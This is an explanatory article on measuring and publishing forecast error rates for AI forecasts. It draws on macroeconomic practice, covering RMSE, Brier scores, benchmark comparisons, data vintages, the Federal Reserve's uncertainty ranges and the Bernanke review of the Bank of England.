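# Publishing Error Rates in AI Forecasting: Lessons from Macroeconomic Forecasts

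## What is a forecast error rate?

A forecast error rate measures how far a set of past forecasts missed. If an economist forecasts next year's inflation every January for twenty years and compares each forecast with the inflation that followed, the result is a list of twenty errors. Their typical size is a reasonable first guess at how wrong the next forecast will be. Macroeconomic forecasters, who predict growth, inflation and unemployment, have published records of this kind for decades. Most of the many people who now forecast artificial intelligence have not.

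AI forecasting means forecasting the progress, adoption and effects of AI. Forecasts that AI systems make, such as those about elections or the weather, are automated forecasts, which are a separate subject.

### Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes several kinds of AI forecaster. Some extend trends. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and forecasters can extend the trend. Others model compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, and predict when it will match an estimate of the human brain's computation. Survey organisers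 question panels of AI researchers. On the platform Metaculus and in forecasting tournaments, many people give probabilities and are scored on them. Scenario writers describe a dated sequence of future events. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, runs from the systems of that spring to the automation of AI research. Company leaders also forecast, usually in essays and letters to officials. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun.

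Anyone can check a forecast of a company's revenue, or of a score on an AI benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), within a year or so. Effects on jobs take longer to show and are harder to separate from everything else that affects employment. Forecasts of when AI will surpass human abilities take the longest to check. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. The estimate moved by 13 years, but its error can't be measured yet because there is no outcome to compare it with.

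Two forecasts can also seem to conflict and both come true. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The researcher is forecasting when AGI will exist, while the economist is forecasting when it will have spread through the economy.

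### From a forecast to an error

For scoring purposes, a forecast is a dated statement about how some quantity or event will turn out. Its horizon is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in January about the following December has a horizon of eleven months. The outcome is what happened. Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, using rules fixed in advance.

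Resolving a forecast means establishing what happened. This is usually straightforward for inflation, because a statistical office publishes the number, but it can be much harder for AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. One question was whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models' powers of persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question could not be resolved. Another question concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median forecast was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%. But the starting figure that forecasters saw, 24%, came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's best result for the model behind the starting figure was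 18.7%, so the gap between the two testers was several times the size of the forecast error.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar difficulty in METR's task-length measure, which was revised from version 1.0 to version 1.1. Among the seven systems with results on both, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one (with so few systems, the plausible range is 2.0 to 2.6). A forecast that named the measure without the version could therefore resolve differently depending on which version was used. A usable resolution rule has to specify the version, the tester and the test conditions.

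A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the error was +$14.4 billion.

Calculating an error rate requires more than one error, preferably from forecasts of the same quantity at the same horizon. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster predicts every December what percentage of a country's firms will be using AI a year later. When the forecaster began, 10% of firms were using AI, up from 6% the year before.

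| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 26 | +6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 29 | 30 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 36 | +4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sum | | | +11 | 13 | 55 |

Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept. Here it is 11 ÷ 5, or +2.2 percentage points, so this forecaster tends to guess low. Bias is a poor measure of the size of the misses, because a forecaster who missed by +10 and −10 in alternate years would have almost no bias. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which is 13 ÷ 5, or 2.6 points. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which is √(55 ÷ 5) = √11, or about 3.3 points.

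All three measures are in the same units as the quantity being forecast. RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and the gap widens when a few large misses dominate, because squaring gives them extra weight. Year 3 accounts for 36 of the 55 points of squared error. RMSE is therefore the better summary for anyone harmed more by one miss of six points than by six misses of one point.

### Compared with what?

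Whether an error of 3.3 points is good depends on how hard the quantity was to forecast. The usual solution is to compare the error with that of a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. (This is different from an AI benchmark, which is a test for AI systems.) The historical average is a natural benchmark for quantities that stay near a steady level, such as inflation in a stable economy. Other common rules are to predict no change or to predict that the recent trend will continue.

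In the invented case, a no-change rule repeats last year's figure each time. It misses by 5, 4, 7, 4 and 6 points, for an RMSE of 5.3, and the forecaster looks skilled by comparison. A trend rule adds last year's rise to last year's figure. It forecasts 14, 20, 23, 33 and 34, misses by +1, −1, +3, −3 and +2, and has an RMSE of 2.2, so the forecaster would have done better by using it. A no-change rule is easy to beat when a quantity rises every year, as most of the quantities that interest AI forecasters do.

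Forecasts often fail to beat even a no-change forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* reports a finding that, across several businesses, half of all forecasts did no better. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treats comparison with reasonable alternatives as fundamental to evaluating forecasts, along with setting the criteria beforehand and collecting a large sample of errors.

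Comparison with a benchmark can also show that a forecaster did relatively well despite large errors. The Bank of England's recent inflation forecasts missed by a lot, but *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that they remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. Inflation was hard for everybody to forecast in those years, and the raw errors alone would have made the Bank look incompetent.

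A benchmark forecast also makes it possible to compare errors in percentage points with errors in billions of dollars, because the ratio of a forecaster's error to the benchmark's has no units. The invented forecaster's RMSE is 0.62 times that of the no-change forecast, and this figure can be compared with a similar ratio for revenue. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* warns against dividing the errors one by one, because the benchmark's error is close to zero in some years, which makes the ratios so large that they have no well-defined average. Dividing one average by the other avoids this problem but requires several forecasts of the same series.

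### Probabilities and ranges

Many AI forecasts concern events, and the honest form for those is a probability. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns exactly 0.25. (The squaring also means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe.)

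In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, for chemical and biological threats, and for model autonomy were 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and they average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to support much of a conclusion, particularly when one company's assessments settled them all.

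Probability scores also need benchmark forecasts. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) reports that the median AI expert had a Brier score of 0.19 on a list of narrow tasks, where lower is better. Levermore also calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if every date had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.27 if every date had been earlier by the same factor. The experts' own dates beat both alternatives, which is better evidence of skill than the 0.19 alone.

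A hit rate is a poorer measure because it ignores how likely each outcome looked when the forecast was made. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 53% as hits, which is more record-keeping than most AI forecasters have done. One hit was a forecast that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. That forecast deserves more credit if the deal looked likely to go through at the time.

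For quantities, forecasters can state a range and a probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Suppose the invented forecaster had called "plus or minus 3 points" an 80% range. Three of the five outcomes fell inside, so coverage was 60%. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because with only five forecasts, a forecaster with well-calibrated 80% ranges would get three or fewer outcomes inside them about one time in four. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the ranges are, so a range from 0 to 100 would have contained every outcome but been useless.

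Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 111 valid 80% ranges for AI company revenue, and only 57.7% of them contained the outcome. All the ranges were for the same number, so the misses reflect one surprise that many people shared. Respondents were too sure about revenue in 2025, but it would take many different outcomes to establish whether they are generally too sure.

### The proposal, and two doubts about it

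The case for publishing errors is clearest in central banking. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains why the Federal Reserve publishes the RMSE of past forecasts with its projections. Almost every precise forecast is wrong, and people who don't know how large a normal error is will take each one for incompetence. Asking forecasters how sure they are does not solve this, because psychologists find that people, including experts, understate their uncertainty, often by a wide margin and even after a warning. Past errors come from forecasts made under real conditions, before anyone knew the answer. At least in macroeconomics, the leading US forecasters also differ so little in average accuracy that one forecaster's past errors can be used in place of another's.

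Applied to AI, the proposal in its strongest form is that readers can't judge how much to rely on a forecast unless it is published with the past errors of similar forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each say that 42% of firms will use AI next year. Similar forecasts by the first have had an RMSE of 2 percentage points, and by the second 15. In US macroeconomic forecasting, about 70% of outcomes have fallen within one RMSE of the forecast. If the same holds for AI, the first forecast implies a range of 40% to 44% and the second 27% to 57%, a difference that would matter to a ministry sizing a training budget. The quality of a forecaster's argument is a poor substitute for past errors, since forecasts that missed badly often came with good arguments too.

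People in AI forecasting have asked for something similar. The forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* argues that people should claim a track record only if their forecasts were registered in advance, unambiguous, numerical, and too numerous for their success to be a fluke.

Macroeconomics may not be the right model for AI forecasting. Statistical offices publish the same series year after year, most forecasts come due within a few years, and the Federal Reserve can average over two decades of errors. Even so, the Reserve Bank of Australia paper warns that the method assumes the past is a good guide to the future, and that its estimates depend on the period chosen. AI forecasters have much less to work with. Tests that their designers expected to last for years have saturated within months. AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so forecasts of its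 arrival have no errors to measure, and it isn't obvious which past forecasts are "similar" to them. Sarma and colleagues think the field resembles early climate projection or pandemic modelling more than mature economic forecasting.

The other doubt is whether publishing errors would do any good. Defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way, and if they do, an error rate might change few decisions. A worse forecaster can also have the better record. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. Until the catastrophe comes, which typically takes decades, a forecaster who says 2% every year will have a slightly worse record than one who says 0%. If one catastrophe occurs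 in fifty years, the Brier penalties add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%.

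## How do macroeconomic forecasters record and publish their errors?

Calculating an error rate requires a record of past forecasts. In the United States, the oldest quarterly collection is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional arm of the US central bank. The Federal Reserve uses the survey and five other sources to estimate how wrong its own projections are likely to be. Several other official forecasters publish reports on their errors, and differences in their procedures affect the size of the errors they publish.

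### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The panelists forecast for a living, mostly at forecasting firms, banks and trade groups, though a few are academics. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes the timetable. Every quarter, the staff send out a questionnaire as soon as the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP. Panelists have just over a week to answer, and the results appear about two weeks after the GDP estimate. The deadline falls before the government's first revision, so all panelists work from the same official data.

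The questions cover growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates, house building and corporate profits, among other things. For most of them, a panelist gives one number for the current quarter and one for each of the next four, plus annual averages for this year and next. For growth, inflation and unemployment, panelists also spread probabilities over ranges, so a panelist might put a 30% chance on GDP growth between 2.0% and 2.9%. They also forecast average inflation over the next ten years.

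Panelists also give the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the following four. The survey doesn't ask for the probability of a recession, so readers who want one have to make do with these figures, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Asking about GDP is sensible because anyone can look up whether it fell, whereas a committee of economists decides after the fact when a US recession began. People who write questions about AI face a similar choice between a term that many people care about, such as AGI, and a published figure.

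The survey nearly ended in 1990. Its original sponsors, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, had lost interest, and Victor Zarnowitz, the economist who had promoted it for two decades, had retired. Dean Croushore of the Philadelphia Fed, who had just used the data in a research project, arranged for the bank to take over. By then one quarter was missing. He and a colleague could fill the gap only because panelists had kept printed copies of the forecasts they made at the time and supplied them on request.

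Anyone can now download every panelist's answers from the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page, which also has error statistics, a 62-page guide to the variables and a 46-page list of corrections to the historical data. The report on the third-quarter 2026 survey went out with the previous quarter's figures in some columns, so the staff replaced it and put a notice at the top of the page. Definitions have also changed. "Real output" meant gross national product until 1992 and gross domestic product afterwards, and a researcher who missed the switch would count some of the difference between the two as forecast error.

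The Philadelphia Fed lists who took part in its survey, but its public files identify panelists only by number, and it has refused academics' requests to link names to forecasts. Croushore and Stark trace this policy to work by the economist Owen Lamont, who argued that some forecasters profit from publicity and so gain more from being extreme than from being accurate. Lamont used data from a *Business Week* survey and cited a well-known forecaster who predicted recessions throughout the 1980s. Stark repeated the analysis on the Philadelphia survey and found no such distortion.

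That fits the case for anonymity, though it isn't a clean test because the surveys may differ in other ways. Anonymity also prevents readers from looking up a named economist's record, although they can still work out how accurate the panel and each numbered panelist have been.

### Which version of the outcome?

GDP figures change after publication. The US government issues its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends and revises it at the end of each of the next two months. Every July it revises the figures for the last few years, and about every five years it makes a larger revision that can alter figures as far back as 1947. A data vintage is the version of a statistic available on a particular date.

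Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 2.0%, the first estimate is 2.3%, and a year later the government revises it to 1.6%. The error changes from +0.3 to −0.4 points, so a forecast that looked too low now looks too high.

Stark (2010), *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured how much forecast errors depend on which version of the data is used as the outcome. It scored the survey's forecasts for 1985 to 2007 against five versions: the first release, the figures published one, five and nine quarters later, and the latest data available at the time of the study. For forecasts of growth in the current quarter, the RMSE was 1.40 percentage points against the first release, 1.68, 1.84 and 1.87 against the next three versions, and 1.92 against the latest data, an increase of more than a third. Panelists seem to predict the government's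 first estimate better than its later revisions.

Revisions affect other statistics differently. Stark's RMSE for current-quarter inflation stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 whichever version of the data he used, and the government hardly revises the unemployment rate. For consumer spending, the error generally shrank with later versions. So a reader cannot apply a standard correction to someone else's error rate.

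Comparisons with benchmark forecasts depend less on the version of the data. When the survey beat a simple rule on one version, it usually beat the rule on the others too, though sometimes by less. Against a rule that predicts growth from its own recent values, the survey's lead for the current quarter was nearly 20% on first releases and much smaller on later ones. Stark re-estimated each rule every quarter on the 60 most recent quarters of data, in the vintage panelists had at the time, because today's revised figures would have given the rules information that panelists lacked.

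Forecasters haven't agreed on which vintage of the data to score forecasts against. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Forecasts in Real Time*, still lists the choice of outcome among the difficult issues in correcting forecasts for bias. The first release is arguably what a forecaster was trying to predict, while later versions are closer to what happened in the economy. The Federal Reserve uses the latest data but removes the effect of changes in definition, such as the 1999 decision to count software as investment, because a forecaster in 1995 was predicting a series that excluded software. The Bank of England waits three years for revisions where it can. METR's task-length measure has already been revised, so AI forecasters will have to choose whether to score old forecasts on the version that existed at the time or the current one.

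### How the Federal Reserve turns past errors into ranges

Four times a year, the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publish their projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate. Since late 2007, the Federal Reserve has published the typical size of past forecast errors alongside these projections. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip describe the procedure in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*.

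The calculation starts with forecasts from six sources: the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and Blue Chip, a monthly private survey of business forecasters. The committee's own record would not be enough, because for many years its members forecast at most a year and a half ahead. They also changed their measure of inflation three times between 1989 and 2005, so Reifschneider and Tulip leave out the committee's inflation forecasts.

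Reifschneider and Tulip then sort the forecasts by quarter of publication and by horizon. A forecast of this year's growth is far easier to make in December, when data for most of the year are available, than in March, so an average of the two would describe neither. The White House publishes in late January and late May but finishes its numbers well before then, so Reifschneider and Tulip assign those forecasts to the previous quarter. They prefer forecasts of growth from one fourth quarter to the next, because the committee reports growth that way. For the current and next year, they exclude forecasts of calendar-year averages, which are easier to predict and would make the errors look smaller. At longer horizons, they include these forecasts because too few others are available.

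The Federal Reserve then computes an RMSE over the past twenty years for every combination of source, quarter and horizon, and moves the window forward when a new year of data arrives. Twenty years is a compromise, because a longer window makes the estimate less sensitive to whether it includes a rare disaster, but its oldest errors may come from a time when the economy behaved differently.

Finally, it averages across the sources. For second-quarter forecasts of current-year growth, the five available RMSEs for 1996 to 2015 were 1.40, 1.35, 1.45, 1.37 and 1.43 percentage points, which average 1.40. Some horizons have only one source. For example, only the White House had a second-quarter forecast for growth two years ahead, so its RMSE of 2.19 was used as the estimate.

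An average of RMSEs describes the error of a typical single forecaster. Averaging the forecasts themselves would give a smaller error, because some of the individual errors cancel out. Here the reduction would be small, since the correlations between different forecasters' errors typically range from 0.85 to 0.98.

The Federal Reserve's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* to Congress gives the ranges below, in percentage points, based on summer forecasts for 2006 to 2025.

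| Quantity | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ±1.0 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ±0.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 |

If a committee member projects 3% growth in every year, these figures imply about a 70% probability that growth will be between 1.3% and 4.7% this year, between 1.2% and 4.8% next year, and between 0.8% and 5.2% the year after. The Federal Reserve also draws the ranges as fan charts, in which a shaded band widens around the central projection. The inflation range is narrower for 2028 than for 2027, even though people can't know more about 2028, probably because fewer sources forecast that far ahead and twenty years is a small sample.

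Members then say whether they think uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the twenty-year norm, and whether the risks tilt up or down. This lets them flag changes that past errors can't yet reflect. In well over half of the rounds published up to early 2017, most members called the outlook for the economy more uncertain than normal. Perhaps the preceding twenty years were too calm to be a good benchmark for the period after the financial crisis, or members of such committees may tend to see their own times as unusual.

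### What the 70% assumes

The 70% figure comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve, in which 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. The RMSE can be used as the standard deviation only if forecasts are right on average. A symmetric range assumes that outcomes are as likely to fall above it as below. The method also assumes that the next few years will be about as hard to forecast as the last twenty.

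Reifschneider and Tulip checked these assumptions against the errors for 1996 to 2015. The share of errors within one RMSE varied from 55% to 85%, depending on the quantity and the horizon. At almost every horizon, their tests couldn't rule out a true share of 68%, but Reifschneider and Tulip concede that with so few independent errors the tests would probably miss a real difference from 68%. They also calculated the RMSEs from the same twenty years of errors, so the check doesn't establish how often a range set in advance would have contained the outcome.

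Bias is a clearer problem for interest rates. Forecasters overestimated short-term rates by as much as 1.8 points on average at the longest horizons, and they had tended to overestimate them since the mid-1980s. Reifschneider and Tulip still centre the ranges on the projections because they think forecasters should learn from their mistakes. That is a reasonable hope, but the bias had already lasted about thirty years.

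Symmetric error bands don't work near zero. Unemployment can't be negative, and the Federal Reserve cuts off its interest-rate band at zero, so the band covers less than 70% of outcomes. The rate projections also differ from ordinary forecasts because members state what they think policy should be, not what they predict it will be.

A twenty-year window that includes the crisis of 2007 to 2009 implies that such a crisis happens once every twenty years. The window behind the July 2026 ranges includes both that crisis and the pandemic. By 2030 the crisis years will have dropped out, and the ranges may narrow even if forecasters have not improved.

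### Error reports from other official forecasters

The Federal Reserve's table gives the size of past errors but not their causes. Budget offices go further, partly because governments have to answer for money they spent based on a forecast. The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts for the US Congress, reviews its economic forecasting record about every two years and compares its errors with those of the White House and the Blue Chip survey. In the UK, the law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess its past forecasts at least once a year, and its evaluation reports cover the public finances as well as the economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for most countries twice a year and keeps the old ones in a public database. It has no regular error report like the OBR's, but occasional studies evaluate its forecasts, including one by its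 own Independent Evaluation Office in 2014.

Official forecasts often rest on assumptions chosen for reasons other than realism. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that current policy will continue, and the White House assumes that its budget proposals will pass. If Congress passes a large tax cut six months later, part of the resulting error comes from the policy change rather than from a misunderstanding of the economy. Reifschneider and Tulip think the effect on forecasts of growth and inflation is probably small, since the central bank would act to offset much of the change. The issue became more prominent at the Bank of England.

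### The Bernanke review

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He and his team held about 60 interviews. He also spent the three weeks before an interest rate decision at the Bank, sat in on the meeting where it was made, and compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks and of private UK forecasters.

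*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, and that other forecasters' accuracy had fallen by a similar amount. The pandemic, the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and broken supply chains affected all of them at once, and Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. Central banks use similar methods, though, so a shared flaw would produce the same pattern, and Bernanke acknowledges this possibility.

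Bernanke's sharpest criticism was of the Bank's software and models. Some key software was out of date, and the main economic model, COMPASS, had serious shortcomings that staff had patched over the years until the system was unwieldy. Staff were so busy producing the current forecast that they had little capacity left to learn from previous ones. Each new forecast started from the last one with small adjustments, and the staff and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, used their judgement to compensate for problems in the models. Bernanke worried that these habits could hide a structural break, a lasting change in how the economy behaves, because a model's failures don't show up in the published forecast if people keep correcting it by hand.

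Bernanke made twelve recommendations. Four concern the infrastructure: modernise the data software, assign more staff to maintaining the models, replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, and build certain features into the new or overhauled model. For example, the model should not assume that people's long-run inflation expectations will stay low.

Three more recommendations concern how forecasts feed into decisions. The fifth, which bears most directly on track records, would have staff flag significant errors and trace their sources, especially errors not explained by surprises in the assumed path of interest rates, energy prices and similar variables. Staff would then routinely discuss with the committee whether the models or judgements needed to change. The sixth would let staff win promotion by building expertise in one area, whereas the existing system pushed them to change fields. The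 seventh would have the committee regularly consider alternative scenarios, partly to work out how much of past errors came from judgement, from assumptions and from other sources.

Four of the recommendations concern communication. The Bank should publish some of those scenarios, play down the central forecast, shorten the policy statement that goes with it and drop its fan charts. The reason to play down the central forecast is that it assumes interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, and the committee may not believe in that path. When it doesn't, the published forecast isn't quite the committee's own view, and a later miss is hard to interpret. The last recommendation is to phase in all the changes, starting with the infrastructure.

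The Federal Reserve publishes fan charts, but Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its own, which it had published since the 1990s and was known for. In his recommendations, reprinted in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* (2024), he wrote that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and got little attention from the public. He also wanted the Bank to drop its mean forecasts and describe risks in words.

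He criticised the charts as the Bank published them, with their width and tilt set by the committee's judgement. The Federal Reserve instead takes the width of its bands from past errors and reports members' judgements separately. Reifschneider and Tulip cite research that casts doubt on the accuracy of the Bank's past judgements about the direction of risk. The review is therefore stronger evidence against judgemental fan charts than against printing past errors, although the complaint that the public ignores such charts could apply to both. *Leading economists make recommendations to improve the UK's inflation forecasting* (King's College London, 2024) reports that economists had mixed feelings about losing the fan chart and gave scenarios qualified support.

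### What the Bank of England has done since

On the day the review came out, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not worked for communicating risk to the public, but it wanted to consider whether scenarios could replace them. Scenarios have since become more prominent. For the Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), staff released a spreadsheet with projections for the scenarios as well as the central case. However, scenarios usually come without probabilities, so they can't be scored the way forecasts can, and less of what a bank publishes can be scored when it shifts its emphasis from forecasts to scenarios.

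The Bank of England published its *Forecast Evaluation Report*, the first of a planned series, in January 2026 in response to Bernanke's fifth recommendation. Staff examined the forecasts for inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment from 2015 to 2025. For each variable, they checked how large the errors were, whether they tended to fall in one direction, and whether the forecasters had made good use of what they knew at the time. They also compared the forecasts with the average of outside forecasters and with three models, which they re-ran using only the data available on each date.

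The Bank's forecasts did at least as well as the alternatives overall, which agrees with the outside assessment in *Forecasting for monetary policy*. They did worse on the labour market, where the Bank had overpredicted unemployment since 2015 and a simple rule based on past unemployment beat its forecasts at horizons of up to a year.

Bank staff also tried to explain the large forecast error of 2022. When they re-ran the 2021 forecast using the actual path of energy prices, the error fell by about half. Other global surprises accounted for most of the rest. In the speech *Central reservations*, Monetary Policy Committee member Taylor (2026) concludes that a conditional forecast is a "what-if" exercise, which will be wrong when its conditions do not hold.

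That is fair, but this kind of exercise is weaker evidence than a comparison with benchmarks. The split depends on the Bank's own account of how energy prices affect inflation, and the Bank has an obvious interest in how its worst miss is explained. To its credit, the Bank also reported errors that the surprises could not explain. Its forecasts for inflation and wages remained too low after 2022, and staff suspect a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and pay.

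Outsiders can check much of this because *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical detail and the Bank is releasing the code and data. They can rerun the evaluation with first releases instead of the mature figures, which take three years to arrive. The Bank's staff found that its forecasts of growth and the labour market look better when judged against first releases.

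Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, wrote in the foreword that whether a policy forecast helps the committee discuss the outlook and set interest rates well matters more than its accuracy. His view is similar to the doubt about whether published error rates would change any decisions on AI. The Bank publishes its errors anyway, because they show where its understanding of the economy is wrong.

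The Bank's forecasts used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". They are now projections, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of members accept as reasonable baselines. The evaluation covers forecasts up to August 2025, and the Bank cautions that it made and used those forecasts differently from the ones it publishes today.

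## How large are macroeconomic forecast errors?

Between 1996 and 2015, forecasts of US growth made late in the year typically missed that year's figure by about 0.9 percentage points. Forecasts made a year or more ahead typically missed by about 2 points, which is large for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. The table below gives RMSEs in percentage points for forecasts made in the fourth quarter, from *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* by David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip. Each RMSE is an average across the official and private forecasters they compared.

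| Quantity | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.88 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Interest rate on three-month government debt | 0.11 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.41 |

Errors for growth level off at roughly 2 percentage points after a year or so, and errors for inflation at roughly 1 point. Errors for unemployment and interest rates keep growing as the forecast horizon lengthens. If forecasters expect unemployment to stay near 5% and inflation near 2%, unemployment of 3% or 7% three years later would not be surprising, nor would inflation of 1% or 3%. A central bank would set very different interest rates in those cases.

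The errors for the same year are small largely because the forecasts were made late in the year. Forecasts of the same year's growth made in the first quarter had an RMSE of 1.62 points, nearly twice as large.

### Are some forecasters better than others?

The average RMSEs in the table are close to those of individual forecasters. When forecasters predict the same quantity at the same time of year, their RMSEs usually differ by only one or two tenths of a point.

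To check whether even those gaps could be due to chance, Reifschneider and Tulip used a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The test subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's in each period. If the two are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test then divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. If the forecasters are equally accurate, the result falls outside about plus or minus 2 only about 5% of the time.

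The invented forecaster of AI adoption makes a convenient example. That forecaster's squared errors over five years were 1, 1, 36, 1 and 16, and those of the trend rule were 1, 1, 9, 9 and 4. The differences are 0, 0, 27, −8 and 12, with an average of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 13.6. The standard error is 13.6 ÷ √5, or 6.1, so the test statistic is 1.0. Two equally good forecasters would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The trend rule had an RMSE a third lower, and five years of data still can't rule out luck. (With so few observations, the 30% is itself only a rough figure.)

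Forecasts for two or three years ahead overlap, so a single surprise can cause errors in several consecutive forecasts. The standard error has to allow for this. With more than two forecasters, the test checks whether all the average differences are zero at once.

Reifschneider and Tulip applied the test to forecasts for 1984 to 2015. In almost 90% of the combinations of quantity, quarter and horizon, they could not reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, usually by a wide margin. For next year's GDP growth, differences as large as the ones they found would arise by chance 65% to 82% of the time. Most of the exceptions were at very short horizons, where the Federal Reserve's staff did best. The staff usually finish their last forecast of the year in mid-December, when they have data that some of the other forecasters lack.

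A test on three decades of data would miss small differences in skill, but these wouldn't matter much when everyone's errors are 1 or 2 points. A more serious limitation is that most of these forecasters are groups. The Blue Chip figure is an average of many business economists, and the Federal Reserve staff forecast combines the judgement of many people, so the result doesn't establish that individual economists are equally accurate. The ranking can also change over time, as *Forecasting for monetary policy* points out, and a test on the whole sample averages over such changes. The New York Fed's *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that the bank's own model predicted GDP growth in the years after the 2008 crisis quite a bit better than the median member of the Federal Open Market Committee, though about as well as private forecasters.

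Results from other countries are similar. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared IMF growth forecasts with those of Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of private economists. At a horizon of 15 months, the private average was more accurate in 47 of 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14. The IMF was significantly more accurate in 3.

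### Why agreement is weak evidence

These forecasters are equally accurate largely because they make the same mistakes. The US forecasters' errors have correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 with one another, and abroad the errors of the IMF and the private forecasters have a correlation above 0.9. When one of them is too optimistic about next year, the others almost certainly are too.

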